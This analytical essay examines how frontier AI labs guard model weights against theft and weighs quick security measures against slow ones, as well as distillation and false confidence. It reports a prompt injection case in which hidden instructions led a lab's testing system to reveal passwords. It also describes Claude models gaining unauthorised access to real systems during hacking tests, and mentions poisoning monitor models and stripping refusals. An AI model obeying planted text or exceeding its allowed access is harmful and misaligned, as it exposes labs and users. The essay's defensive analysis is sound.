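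Staff at FireEye, the State Department and Kaspersky discovered intrusions by noticing, respectively, an unexpected phone, unusual access to mailboxes and odd network traffic. Signatures played little part, and rewriting the malware would not have hidden any of these signs. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) recommends moving from fixed signatures to looking for unusual behaviour. Counting the bytes that leave a weight server is an especially robust way to do this, because the count is the same whichever program sends them.

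Attackers are also using AI to find flaws in monitoring tools. A Chinese-speaking group described in Anthropic's report found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in a major security product that companies install to detect intruders. A lab that uses such a product as its only alarm is more exposed than it was a year ago. Sending logs straight to a separate machine and treating a sudden stop in them as an alarm would help.

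AI also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a theft, which reduces the value of discovering it late. Investigators used to take skilled work as a sign of a state attacker, but Anthropic reports that criminals and a lone activist now run campaigns that would have needed many specialists a year earlier. Intruders who run AI on a victim's stolen account also make their activity look like the victim's.

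When an attacker uses a hosted model, the model's developer can see some of the attack and ban the attacker. A state can avoid this by running an openly available model on its own computers. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a July 2026 attack on Taiwanese government systems in which up to eight AI agents worked for four days, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The security firm that investigated could not determine which model the attackers had used.

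There is less evidence about how much AI helps defenders notice intruders, but security staff get far more alerts than they can investigate, and a model could read all of them. In an invented example, a lab gets 1,000 alerts a day, and its staff have time to investigate 50, chosen at random. An intruder causes one alert every ten days. Each of those alerts has a 5% chance of reaching a person, so the lab takes 200 days on average to find the intruder. If a model reads every alert and, half of the time, ranks the intruder's among the day's 50 most suspicious, the average falls to 20 days. The lab's chance of stopping a 14.5-day theft rises from 7% to 52%.

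Using a model to sort security alerts would be a quick measure, and frontier labs have better access to strong models than almost anyone else. But an intruder can manipulate the model through text he knows it will read. The criminal who attacked thirty AI companies hid instructions in material that one company's automated testing system processed, and the system revealed its passwords. A lab that uses a model this way therefore still needs some alarms that no text can suppress, such as a cap on outgoing data.

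## What is gained if the strongest attackers still succeed

Quick measures could still be useful even if one of the world's best state hacking services makes a lab's model a top priority and gets the weights whatever the lab has done in the past year. They would be useful if they kept the model from other thieves or delayed the state's theft. How useful depends partly on what a rival could get without stealing anything, and on how much the measures slow the lab's own research.

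### Keeping the model from everyone else

Only a few states can mount a top-priority operation. If quick measures stop everyone else, fewer parties get the model, and the states that get it have reasons to guard it. A government with a stolen model that could help design a pathogen does not want terrorists to have it too, and its spies lose their advantage if they share it widely. They might pass it to an ally, but they would gain little by posting it online. A criminal gang, by contrast, might sell copies to anyone who pays.

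Criminal gangs are already trying to steal AI models. The criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in 2026 wanted an unreleased Claude model. RAND designed the SL3 benchmark to stop crime syndicates and insiders, so quick measures only have to work as intended to stop these attackers.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has similar priorities. Hendrycks (2025), *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, introduces *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper he wrote with Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain.) He calls SL5 "remarkably daunting" and arguably much less crucial than security against insiders and non-state attackers, which he puts at SL3 or SL4. He argues that powerful states can deter one another, for example by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, but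 nobody can reliably deter a terrorist group. He also wants governments to track advanced AI chips as they track nuclear material, so that such a group would find it harder to run a stolen model.

In a hypothetical example, a state is certain to get the weights, and each of 20 criminal groups has a 5% chance of stealing them too. Quick measures cut each group's chance to 1%. The table shows the chance that at least one group gets the model, assuming that any leak from the state reaches one of them.

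| Chance that the state's copy leaks | Criminal group gets the model, before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | 18% |
| 10% | 68% | 26% |
| 50% | 82% | 59% |
| 90% | 96% | 92% |

The benefit is large if the state guards its copy well and very small if it doesn't.

States have a mixed record of guarding secrets. In 2017, hackers whom the American government linked to North Korea built the WannaCry attack around an exploit that had leaked from the NSA. The Chinese contractor i-Soon lost files to a leak in 2024, and Ellis describes elite Chinese teams passing exploits to less skilled ones. Weights are much larger than an exploit, so a state could more easily keep them in one guarded place. But a state would steal a model to use it, and the likely users include its own AI companies. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI publish the weights of many of their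 models. If one of them trained a new model on a stolen model's answers and published it, criminals who had failed to steal the original could download a model with much of its capability.

The benefit also depends on other labs' security. Several companies may build comparable models within a year of the first, and a criminal group can steal from whichever has the weakest security. If only one lab reaches SL3, it protects its own investment but may barely reduce the chance that criminals get such a model.

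People also disagree about which thief to fear most. Keeping criminals out does little for someone whose main worry is that China will overtake the United States, because the theft they fear would still happen. Hendrycks thinks that a state controlling a superintelligence might gain complete power over the world's future, and he expects rival states to prevent this by sabotaging any project that comes close. But a state can only respond to what it detects, and a thief could use a stolen model secretly for years. The case for reducing the number of thieves is therefore strongest for harms that a single reckless group could cause, such as releasing an engineered pathogen, and weak for a shift in power between states.

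Reducing the number of capable intruders also reduces the number of potential saboteurs. An intruder who cannot copy terabytes out of a network might still insert a small amount of poisoned data, for example to corrupt an AI system that the lab uses to monitor its strongest model. Access limits and second-person approval can help prevent this, but a limit on outgoing data does not.

### What a delay is worth

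A lab may be able to delay a thief whom it cannot stop. This matters because models age quickly. If a stolen model's worth halves every h months, then after a delay of d months

share of the worth that remains = 2^(−d/h)

Nobody has measured h directly. One possible figure is about eight months, which is how often better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance between 2012 and 2023, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. This rate is a rough guide to what a thief saves by not building an equivalent model. The true h may be shorter, because chips improved too. Brundage also thought, in early 2025, that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in large language models.

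The table uses two copying times worked out earlier for a 2 TB model compressed 16-fold, and a six-month delay for comparison.

| Delay | Worth left if h is 8 months | Worth left if h is 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14.5 days (100 kB per second) | 96% | 92% |
| 6 months | 59% | 35% |
| 15 months (RAND's example of a hardware limit) | 27% | 7% |

A software limit that makes copying the weights take two weeks hinders the thief very little by itself. It is useful mainly because it gives the lab time to notice the theft. A delay of six months or more is valuable even if nobody notices.

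The formula applies to a state that wants to compete with the lab, since an old model is less useful against rivals with newer ones. It doesn't apply to a terrorist group, because a model that can help make a weapon stays dangerous after a better model comes out. Delay reduces that danger only if people use the time to prepare, for instance by fixing software flaws the model could find.

Delay is also worth much less if the thief keeps access to the lab's network and takes each new model. Suppose a lab releases a model every six months for three years, each model is worth 100 points to a thief on its release day, and h is eight months. Hardening adds six months to the thief's break-in, so he gets the first model when it is worth 59 points. If he then keeps his access, he takes the other five on the day they come out and collects 559 of a possible 600 points, a loss of only 7%. If the lab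 instead removed him after every theft, and he needed six months to get back in each time, he would collect 357 points, a loss of 41%.

A limit on outgoing data delays the thief every time, because he has to send each new model over the same slow connection. Stronger logins and faster software updates may delay him only once. To make him break in again before it trains the next model, the lab has to find and remove intruders by checking for suspicious activity, replacing login credentials and rebuilding machines.

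Delay and theft both matter more if the model can automate AI research. Even a few weeks' delay could be very valuable, and a single theft could do lasting damage. The lab can use such a model to build its successor faster. If research goes three times as fast, a six-month delay is equivalent to 18 months of ordinary progress, and a model stolen after that delay keeps 21% of its worth instead of 59%. But a thief who gets the model early can speed up his own research too. If he has enough chips, he may never need to steal another model, and his lead over everyone else could grow instead of shrinking.

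### What rivals can learn without the weights

A lab could guard its weights perfectly and still lose much of their value to rivals who train their own models on the answers its models give (distillation). *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published by the NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026, accuses six Chinese companies of doing this. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' AI development and say it significantly reduces the time and money they need to train a leading model. They say the six have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that Moonshot AI, for example, used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

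The agencies date DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a source, and Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025. Their account is better evidence that distillation is widespread than of how much it contributed to any particular Chinese model.

The companies buy access through resellers called transfer stations, which get around the American companies' regional restrictions. They spread their requests over several providers and switch automatically when one blocks them. Lawfare, a legal and security publication, cites Anthropic's figure that Chinese labs had 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a typical account could look like a busy customer's.

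Distillation is also cheap. At a hypothetical price of $25 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $250,000, a fortieth of RAND's ceiling for a standard state operation. The rival still has to pay for its own training, but it needs fewer chips than it would without distillation. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) notes that distillation could therefore weaken American limits on chip sales to China.

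However, distillation doesn't produce a full copy. A White House memo from April, quoted in Defense One (2026), said that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Similarly, Brundage said that DeepSeek's R1 was still behind OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks, even if it had learned partly from OpenAI's o1.

Stolen weights give a rival several things that distillation cannot:

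- They can include models that the lab has not released. A distiller can only learn from a model that will answer its questions, and a lab may use its strongest model internally for months before selling access, or never sell it.
- They include abilities that the lab blocks. If a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, a distiller has no answer to copy, but a thief can train the refusals away.
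- They work at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief can run and adapt a stolen model without doing any research of his own.
- They may reveal how the lab built the model, since some technical improvements are visible in the weights themselves.
- The lab cannot cut off the supply. It can close a distiller's accounts, and the American agencies also advise subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers.

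Distillation therefore weakens the case for guarding a model that anyone can pay to use, especially if a better one will soon replace it. It weakens the case much less for an unreleased model or one whose dangerous abilities the lab withholds.

A lab can also take quick measures against distillation. The agencies recommend looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and sharing information with other AI companies and cloud providers. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, consider distillation a good target because it seems to contribute a lot to Chinese models and seems comparatively easy to fix. Brundage is less hopeful because it seems hard to block distillers without making the product worse for everyone else. Governments can help too. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a committee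 of the House of Representatives advanced a bill in April 2026 that would create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them.

Research ideas can leak as well, often in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some ideas are worth more than any single model, because a rival can use them in every model it trains afterwards. An idea is only useful to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, and its value may last from weeks to years. A state with those resources could use leaked ideas to build its own model, but training it would still take time. Guarding the weights can therefore preserve a temporary lead even if the lab's ideas leak.

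### What the measures cost in research

Strict security slows a lab's own work. Researchers may have to wait for approval to run an experiment or use a new tool, or wait for someone to unlock a workspace after a false alarm. They may be unable to export enough data to study how a model works internally, because the data could contain pieces of the weights. Teams that cannot see each other's results are more likely to repeat each other's mistakes. Researchers may also lose the help of the lab's newest model if the lab doesn't trust it.

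Safety research may suffer more than other work. Much of it is testing the most capable model available, trying different kinds of safety training on it, and looking for holes in the systems that monitor it. Many people therefore need wide access to the model that thieves most want. A lab that restricts this access too much could end up understanding its model less well.

Security that slows a lab down could also erase the lead it is meant to protect. Suppose a lab is three months ahead of a rival that develops its own models without stealing. The rival catches up in six months if security halves the lab's pace, but takes five years if security slows the lab by only 5%. The lead may shrink less against a rival that depends on distillation, since slower progress at the lab also gives the rival less to learn from. tilmanr and Schaeffer make this distinction when they ask how the gap between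 American and Chinese models would change if American labs slowed down.

The security measures that slow a lab down are mostly those that interrupt frequent tasks. Suppose 200 researchers each start five experiments a day and wait half an hour for a second person to approve each one. They would spend 10,000 hours waiting in a month of 20 working days. If staff copy the full weights ten times a month and each copy takes two hours to approve, the total wait is 20 hours. A lab would therefore lose very little time by requiring a second person's approval to copy the weights, but a great deal by requiring it for every experiment.

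| Quick measure | Likely effect on research |
|---|---|
| Physical security keys, logging, decoys | Very small |
| Deleting forgotten copies of the weights | Small, once the security team has found them |
| Approval for each copy of the weights | Small, because staff rarely copy them |
| A narrow interface to the weights | Considerable while engineers build it, then moderate |
| Strict limits on experiments' output | Large for research on a model's internal workings |
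| Cutting direct access to a few dozen people | Large, unless a good interface is ready first |

Measures in the upper half of the table are easy to justify even if they only stop criminals. Those in the lower half need a larger benefit to be worthwhile, such as a real chance of delaying a state or catching it while it copies the weights.

The slow measures generally have greater downsides. Hendrycks expects that protecting sensitive information against determined superpowers would seriously reduce American competitiveness in AI. RAND also calls for strong limits on outside software at SL5, which could require a lab to write its own replacements for many tools. That would take engineers away from other work, and the new tools might contain more undiscovered flaws than popular ones that thousands of people have tested.

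Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found a similar pattern in protecting research ideas. Their two lowest security levels impose little burden, the third imposes noticeable constraints, and the highest two are likely to change how the whole organisation works. They expect security to conflict with productivity more for ideas than for weights, because ideas are in so many conversations and documents. Their experts mostly agreed that strong security was disruptive and necessary for stopping the best attackers, but disagreed about whether protecting a given lab's secrets was worth it.

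A lab can reduce the burden by applying the strictest rules only to its newest models. If h is eight months, a 16-month-old model is worth a quarter as much to a competing state as when it was new, so the lab could let many more people experiment on it. This would work well for research that doesn't need the latest model, but less well for safety tests of a new ability, which the older model may not have.

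## Whether partial protection creates false confidence

Quick measures could do harm even if every one of them works. A lab that has issued security keys, capped its outgoing data and cut the number of people with access may feel safe enough to train a more dangerous model, or to put off the buildings and chips it would need against a state. The charge is that this false confidence costs more than the measures save. Anyone who makes the charge has to establish three things:

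1. People see the measures and conclude that the weights are safe from states.
2. They act on that belief, by building riskier models or by delaying the slow measures.
3. The added risk is greater than the protection the quick measures provide.

Researchers can test the belief by comparing what labs say about their security with what outsiders find. Showing that anyone acts on the belief is harder, because it requires finding a decision that would have gone the other way without the measures. Minutes showing that a board approved a training run because a security audit had gone well would be good evidence, but labs keep such records private. Nobody has measured either side of the final comparison, although some arithmetic shows how large the effect would have to be.

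### Safer cars and certified shops

Risk compensation means taking more risks because one feels better protected. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety features by driving less carefully, and that the rules had saved hardly any lives overall. Later researchers mostly found a smaller effect or none.

The comparison between drivers and labs is loose. Drivers get constant feedback about how well their cars brake, but a lab gets almost none about how well it would resist a state attacker, so it can misjudge its protection more badly. On the other hand, a lab's pace depends heavily on its competitors, and it might move just as fast even if it felt unsafe.

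Security certificates are a closer parallel. The American retailer Target passed an assessment against the payment-card industry's security standard in September 2013, according to its chief executive at the time. About two months later, hackers began stealing the card numbers of some 40 million customers. The certificate did not mean Target was safe. But card companies expect every large retailer to meet the standard, so most large retailers that suffer a breach will have passed an assessment, whether or not the standard helps. To show risk compensation, a researcher would have to find that certified companies neglect other defences more than similar uncertified ones.

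### What Anthropic leaves out of scope

If labs believed that quick measures protect them from states, their own documents should show it. Anthropic's show nearly the opposite. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under version 3 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous models. The safeguards for its strongest models at the time, called ASL-3, aim to protect the weights against "most attackers". The report then lists the attackers it does not count:

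- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new combinations of attacks or by recruiting staff
- about ten non-state groups with a state's resources or backing, which can build new attacks from zero-days
- "sophisticated insiders"

The company says that stopping such attackers would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, regardless of skill. These are the employees best placed to steal the weights. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as crime syndicates, so Anthropic could fully meet its ASL-3 goal, which excludes sophisticated insiders, and still fall short of SL3.

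The report also lists ten of Anthropic's main controls, including limits on outgoing data, a second person's approval for access to the weights, physical security keys, a list of approved software for staff computers, and hourly logins for the most powerful accounts. All ten look like quick measures, since a company can build them from existing products. Anthropic makes modest claims for them, saying for instance that the data limits make copying the weights "more time-consuming and detectable". It doesn't publish the limit, so outsiders can't work out whether the copying would take days or years.

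The summary gives a more reassuring picture than the full report. It lists "controls to prevent theft of model weights" among the ASL-3 protections and rates the risk of helping people make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It does not mention that states are out of scope, which is disclosed in the appendices, about a hundred pages in. The omission is less misleading than it sounds, because the risk rating concerns individuals and small groups with limited resources, and a state that stole the model would probably not share it with them. But a policymaker who reads only the summary might easily assume that the controls are meant to prevent theft by China.

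The claim that security measures protect weights from "most attackers" has a similar weakness. Most attackers are amateurs and criminals, so the claim could be true even if every leading intelligence service could take the weights.

The company also says it has tried to align its programme broadly with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, three general standards for how a company runs its controls and manages security and AI. Like Target's certificate, they do not show that the company could stop a particular attacker.

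### The December 2026 assessments

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main finding was that both companies sit at SL3 or slightly below it (ynet, *חשש בארה"ב*, 2026). The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, 2026).

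Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, quotes her as saying that the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what they would need against China.

Anthropic disputed how the assessments had been described. According to Faisal, it said RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to the exact rating, since the true level could be higher or lower. An assessor without access may not know about controls that a lab keeps secret, and may also miss a forgotten copy of the weights or an old account without a second login step.

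The objection matters much less for state attackers, because Anthropic had already conceded that its security fell short. According to Faisal, Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that security for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 was not good enough, that no frontier developer met the bar, and that it was investing heavily to get there. Mehta reports that Anthropic also described existing measures in that document as insufficient against advanced state hackers and sophisticated insiders, which is plainer than February's "out of scope".

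So the best-documented lab does not claim that its weights are safe from a top-tier state attacker. The belief that they are safe could still be common among customers, investors and politicians who never read a risk report. People inside the labs could also have false confidence in particular safeguards, and the evidence for that is better.

### Safeguards that were weaker than their owners thought

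In February, Anthropic counted automatic filters against bioweapons questions among its protections. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's disclosure in August that these filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The company downgraded its February verdict. Nobody stole anything, and filters are not weight security, but a well-funded safety team had published a risk assessment that relied on a safeguard with a large gap, apparently without knowing about the gap.

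Another case comes closer to risk compensation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The testers had switched off the models' own safeguards against hacking, presumably because the test environment was supposed to be closed. But the outside company running that environment had misconfigured it, so the models could reach the internet. Trust in one barrier seems to have made it easier to remove another, and Anthropic calls the result a failure of operational security.

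The February report has a smaller example. When Anthropic's staff use Claude to write software, they usually have to approve each command before it runs, unless they have already allowed that type. Anthropic judges this check weak against even simple attempts to disguise a harmful command. Nearly every command is harmless, so people stop looking carefully, and most users let simpler commands run automatically.

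The same thing could happen when a second person must approve copying the weights. An employee who has approved 500 honest requests may not read the next one closely. This should be less of a problem when requests are rare, which is another reason to require approval for each copy of the weights rather than for every experiment.

Inexperience makes such mistakes more likely. Lohn (2026) told the congressional commission on China that many American AI developers are relative upstarts with little experience of being targeted by sophisticated espionage. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to fix this by hiring, and OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). A former intelligence officer is less likely than a software engineer to think that a security key will stop a foreign intelligence service.

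### Do labs treat security as permission?

A policy like Anthropic's requires ASL-3 protections for a model that could seriously help someone build a weapon, and allows a company that has those protections to release the model. In a sense, this is deliberate risk compensation. The policy does good if it holds back a lab that would otherwise have released the model without the protections, and harm if the lab would otherwise have waited for stronger ones.

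Public evidence suggests that few labs would have waited. The February report justifies continued development on the grounds that the risks are low and that the work keeps Anthropic in a position to do beneficial things. The argument rests mainly on competition and on what the models could not yet do. The report recognises that AI able to automate research could upset the balance of power between nations, and a state would want to steal such a model. Yet the protections it lists for that risk include monitoring the model's abilities and checking for dangerous goals, but not weight security. It rates the risk very low because Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate such research.

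Models have improved since then, but security against states has remained inadequate by Anthropic's own account. By August the company had two successors to Claude Mythos 5, and its staff were heavily using the stronger one, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). In early December the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies threatened current encryption, though ynet notes that American officials saw no immediate or widespread threat. A description of such a discovery might fill only a few pages, so a cap on outgoing data would do almost nothing to protect it.

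All of this fits the claim that labs build riskier systems behind partial protection, but it doesn't show that the protection is the reason. A lab that admits its security is not good enough doesn't have false confidence in it. If the lab carries on anyway, it has decided that stopping would be worse, or that someone else will bear much of the harm.

Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, seems to see it the second way. Faisal reports that she pointed to a mismatch between what labs say about the risks and what they spend on security, and Mehta quotes her saying that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more". (She isn't an entirely independent voice on the rating scale, since RAND thanks her among the experts who contributed to the study.)

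In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo gives an economic explanation for the gap, arguing that a company suffers only a fraction of the harm when somebody compromises its AI. If a foreign state plants a backdoor to use in a future war, the company's profits are unaffected in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security also falls behind rivals that do not.

The right remedy depends on which explanation is true. If labs are falsely confident, better information should change their behaviour. If they know the risk and underinvest anyway, they need regulation or public money, and giving up the quick measures would only make theft easier.

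### What companies and regulators promise

The security promises that Nevo examined in 2025 were weak. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 is not meant to stop even a crime syndicate. OpenAI did not commit to any specific security measure or benchmark, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Either company may have strengthened its promises since.

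A low target can do harm without misleading anyone inside the company, because regulators and rivals may come to regard it as normal. A detailed target creates the opposite problem, because a company can meet it on paper without being secure. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed the controls required at each level, but Anthropic found those lists "overly rigid" and replaced them with general aims. This makes it harder to mistake a completed list for security, but an outsider can check a list much more easily than an aim such as being "highly protected".

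The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to set a security goal stating which attackers their defences are meant to stop. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. Companies therefore have some room to judge whether to include state attackers. A company could reasonably decide that a weak model does not interest states, but it would be hard to say the same of a model that can find thousands of zero-days.

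### Whether quick work displaces slow work

False confidence could also delay the slower security measures. A board that has just paid for a year of security improvements might think the job is done, and the security team has limited staff. RAND advises starting the slowest measures early to prevent this delay.

The December ratings suggest that displacement is not yet the main problem. If it were, the labs should have finished the quick measures and then stopped. But two and a half years after RAND published its one-year list, neither lab is reported to be clearly past SL3. The labs may still have finished the list, since the SL3 benchmark also covers measures that are not on it.

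Mehta reports Rosen's view that better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling supply chains more tightly and restricting staff access, all of which could slow model development. A lab might put off these measures for that reason alone, even if it doesn't believe its quick measures are enough.

Nevo wants the American government to spend two to three years creating "optionality" by preparing the tools for SL5, so that labs could adopt them quickly if AI became important enough to national security. Preparing the tools would not itself slow anyone's research.

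The work would cover software, hardware, staff, buildings and security operations. Defence or energy officials would first pay for small secure data centres that could run finished models but not do the main training. Engineers would use these to test designs, and the centres would also provide emergency protection for a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. Full-scale sites would follow at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and companies would help run them, as with America's national laboratories.

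The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the draft standard for this level, similarly wants a lab to be able, once the groundwork exists, to switch on SL5 within six months.

This is a good answer to the cost of slow measures, but the option of moving to SL5 later can also create false confidence. A lab might feel free to build a very dangerous model because it could always switch later, but moving its own copy of the weights to SL5 won't help if a thief already has them. Suppose a lab with only quick measures has a 55% chance of losing its weights in a year, as in the worst row of the earlier example about top-priority operations. If the risk is steady, the chance of losing them during a six-month switch is about 33%.

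The lab would therefore have to decide on the switch at least six months before the dangerous model existed, based on a forecast of its capabilities. If a model surprised its developers, an emergency shelter would shorten the wait before its weights could be moved. The quick measures would still provide most of the weights' protection until then.

### How much false confidence it would take

The earlier example gives a rough idea of when false confidence would outweigh the benefit. In it, quick measures cut the success rate of standard state operations from 10% to 2%, but the success rate of one big, top-priority operation stays at 60%.

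Suppose also that slow measures take four years to build and then cut the big operation's success rate to 20%. The table shows how much more harmful a stolen model would have to be to cancel the benefit of the quick measures. The last column separately shows how long the slow measures would have to be delayed to add as much risk as the quick measures had removed in the first four years.

| Chance that the lab is a top priority | Yearly theft risk before and after quick measures | Extra harm per theft that cancels the benefit | Delay to slow measures that cancels the benefit |
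|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43%, then 15% | About 190% | 28 years |
| 50% | 50%, then 35% | About 45% | 3 years |
| 90% | 58%, then 55% | About 6% | 4 months |

In the bottom row, quick measures lower the risk by about three percentage points a year, or 12.5 over four years. Each year without the slow measures raises it by 36 points, so delaying them by about four months cancels the entire four-year reduction.

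The charge of false confidence is therefore weak for a lab that mostly faces standard operations and strong for a lab that a state has made a top priority. It also gets stronger if quick measures work less well than the example assumes. If they cut the success rate of standard operations only to 8%, a model 17% more harmful would cancel the benefit even in the top row.

A new model could easily be 17% more harmful to lose than the one before it, and a model that can automate AI research might be many times worse. Four-month delays to building projects are also common. So if quick measures caused such decisions at a lab that a state badly wanted to steal from, they would do more harm than good. But public evidence does not show that they cause them. Labs appear to build stronger models about as fast as they can for competitive reasons, and would probably do so with or without a cap on outgoing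 data.

### Correcting the belief without giving up the measures

A lab can avoid false confidence without dropping its quick measures by saying which attackers it cannot stop. Anthropic does this more clearly than its summary suggests. The statement would be more useful beside the risk ratings, where decision-makers would see it, and with enough detail to show how far the lab's security falls short. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a precise list of weaknesses would help a thief. Parts of the February report are redacted for public safety.

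Attack tests are a better corrective because they do not depend on the lab's opinion of its own security. In September 2026, three researchers in India from a small firm called Hacktron broke into OpenAI with the help of a rival's model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, notes that the work was part of a bug-hunting programme, so the company had invited such attempts. Breaking into a company is several steps short of copying its weights, but if three people at a small firm can break in, a lab cannot safely assume that a state service with a hundred would fail.

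A lab learns much more from a test attack that succeeds than from one that fails. To be 95% confident that a given kind of attack works less than 10% of the time, a lab would need to see 29 independent attempts fail in a row. At one test every three months, that would take more than seven years, and the lab would have changed its systems many times by then. Tests are good at exposing unjustified confidence, but a lab that passes a few of them has learned little about its chances against a state.

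The testers also need capabilities like the attacker's. A commercial firm cannot use a state's stock of zero-days or its methods of recruiting spies. Nevo therefore proposes quarterly "live-fire" exercises led by the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA. Testers would attack important AI systems with zero-days, physical intrusion and deception, sometimes starting with an employee's login. Labs would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

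Current practice falls well short of this. No lab is known to have published the result of a test in which attackers with a state's tools tried to steal its weights. The independent review that Anthropic planned with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers unauthorised hacking by its models, not theft of their weights. Anthropic also says the RAND assessments behind the December ratings were done without access to its systems. The company could best answer those assessments by giving cleared testers that access and publishing the security level they find, while keeping the details secret.
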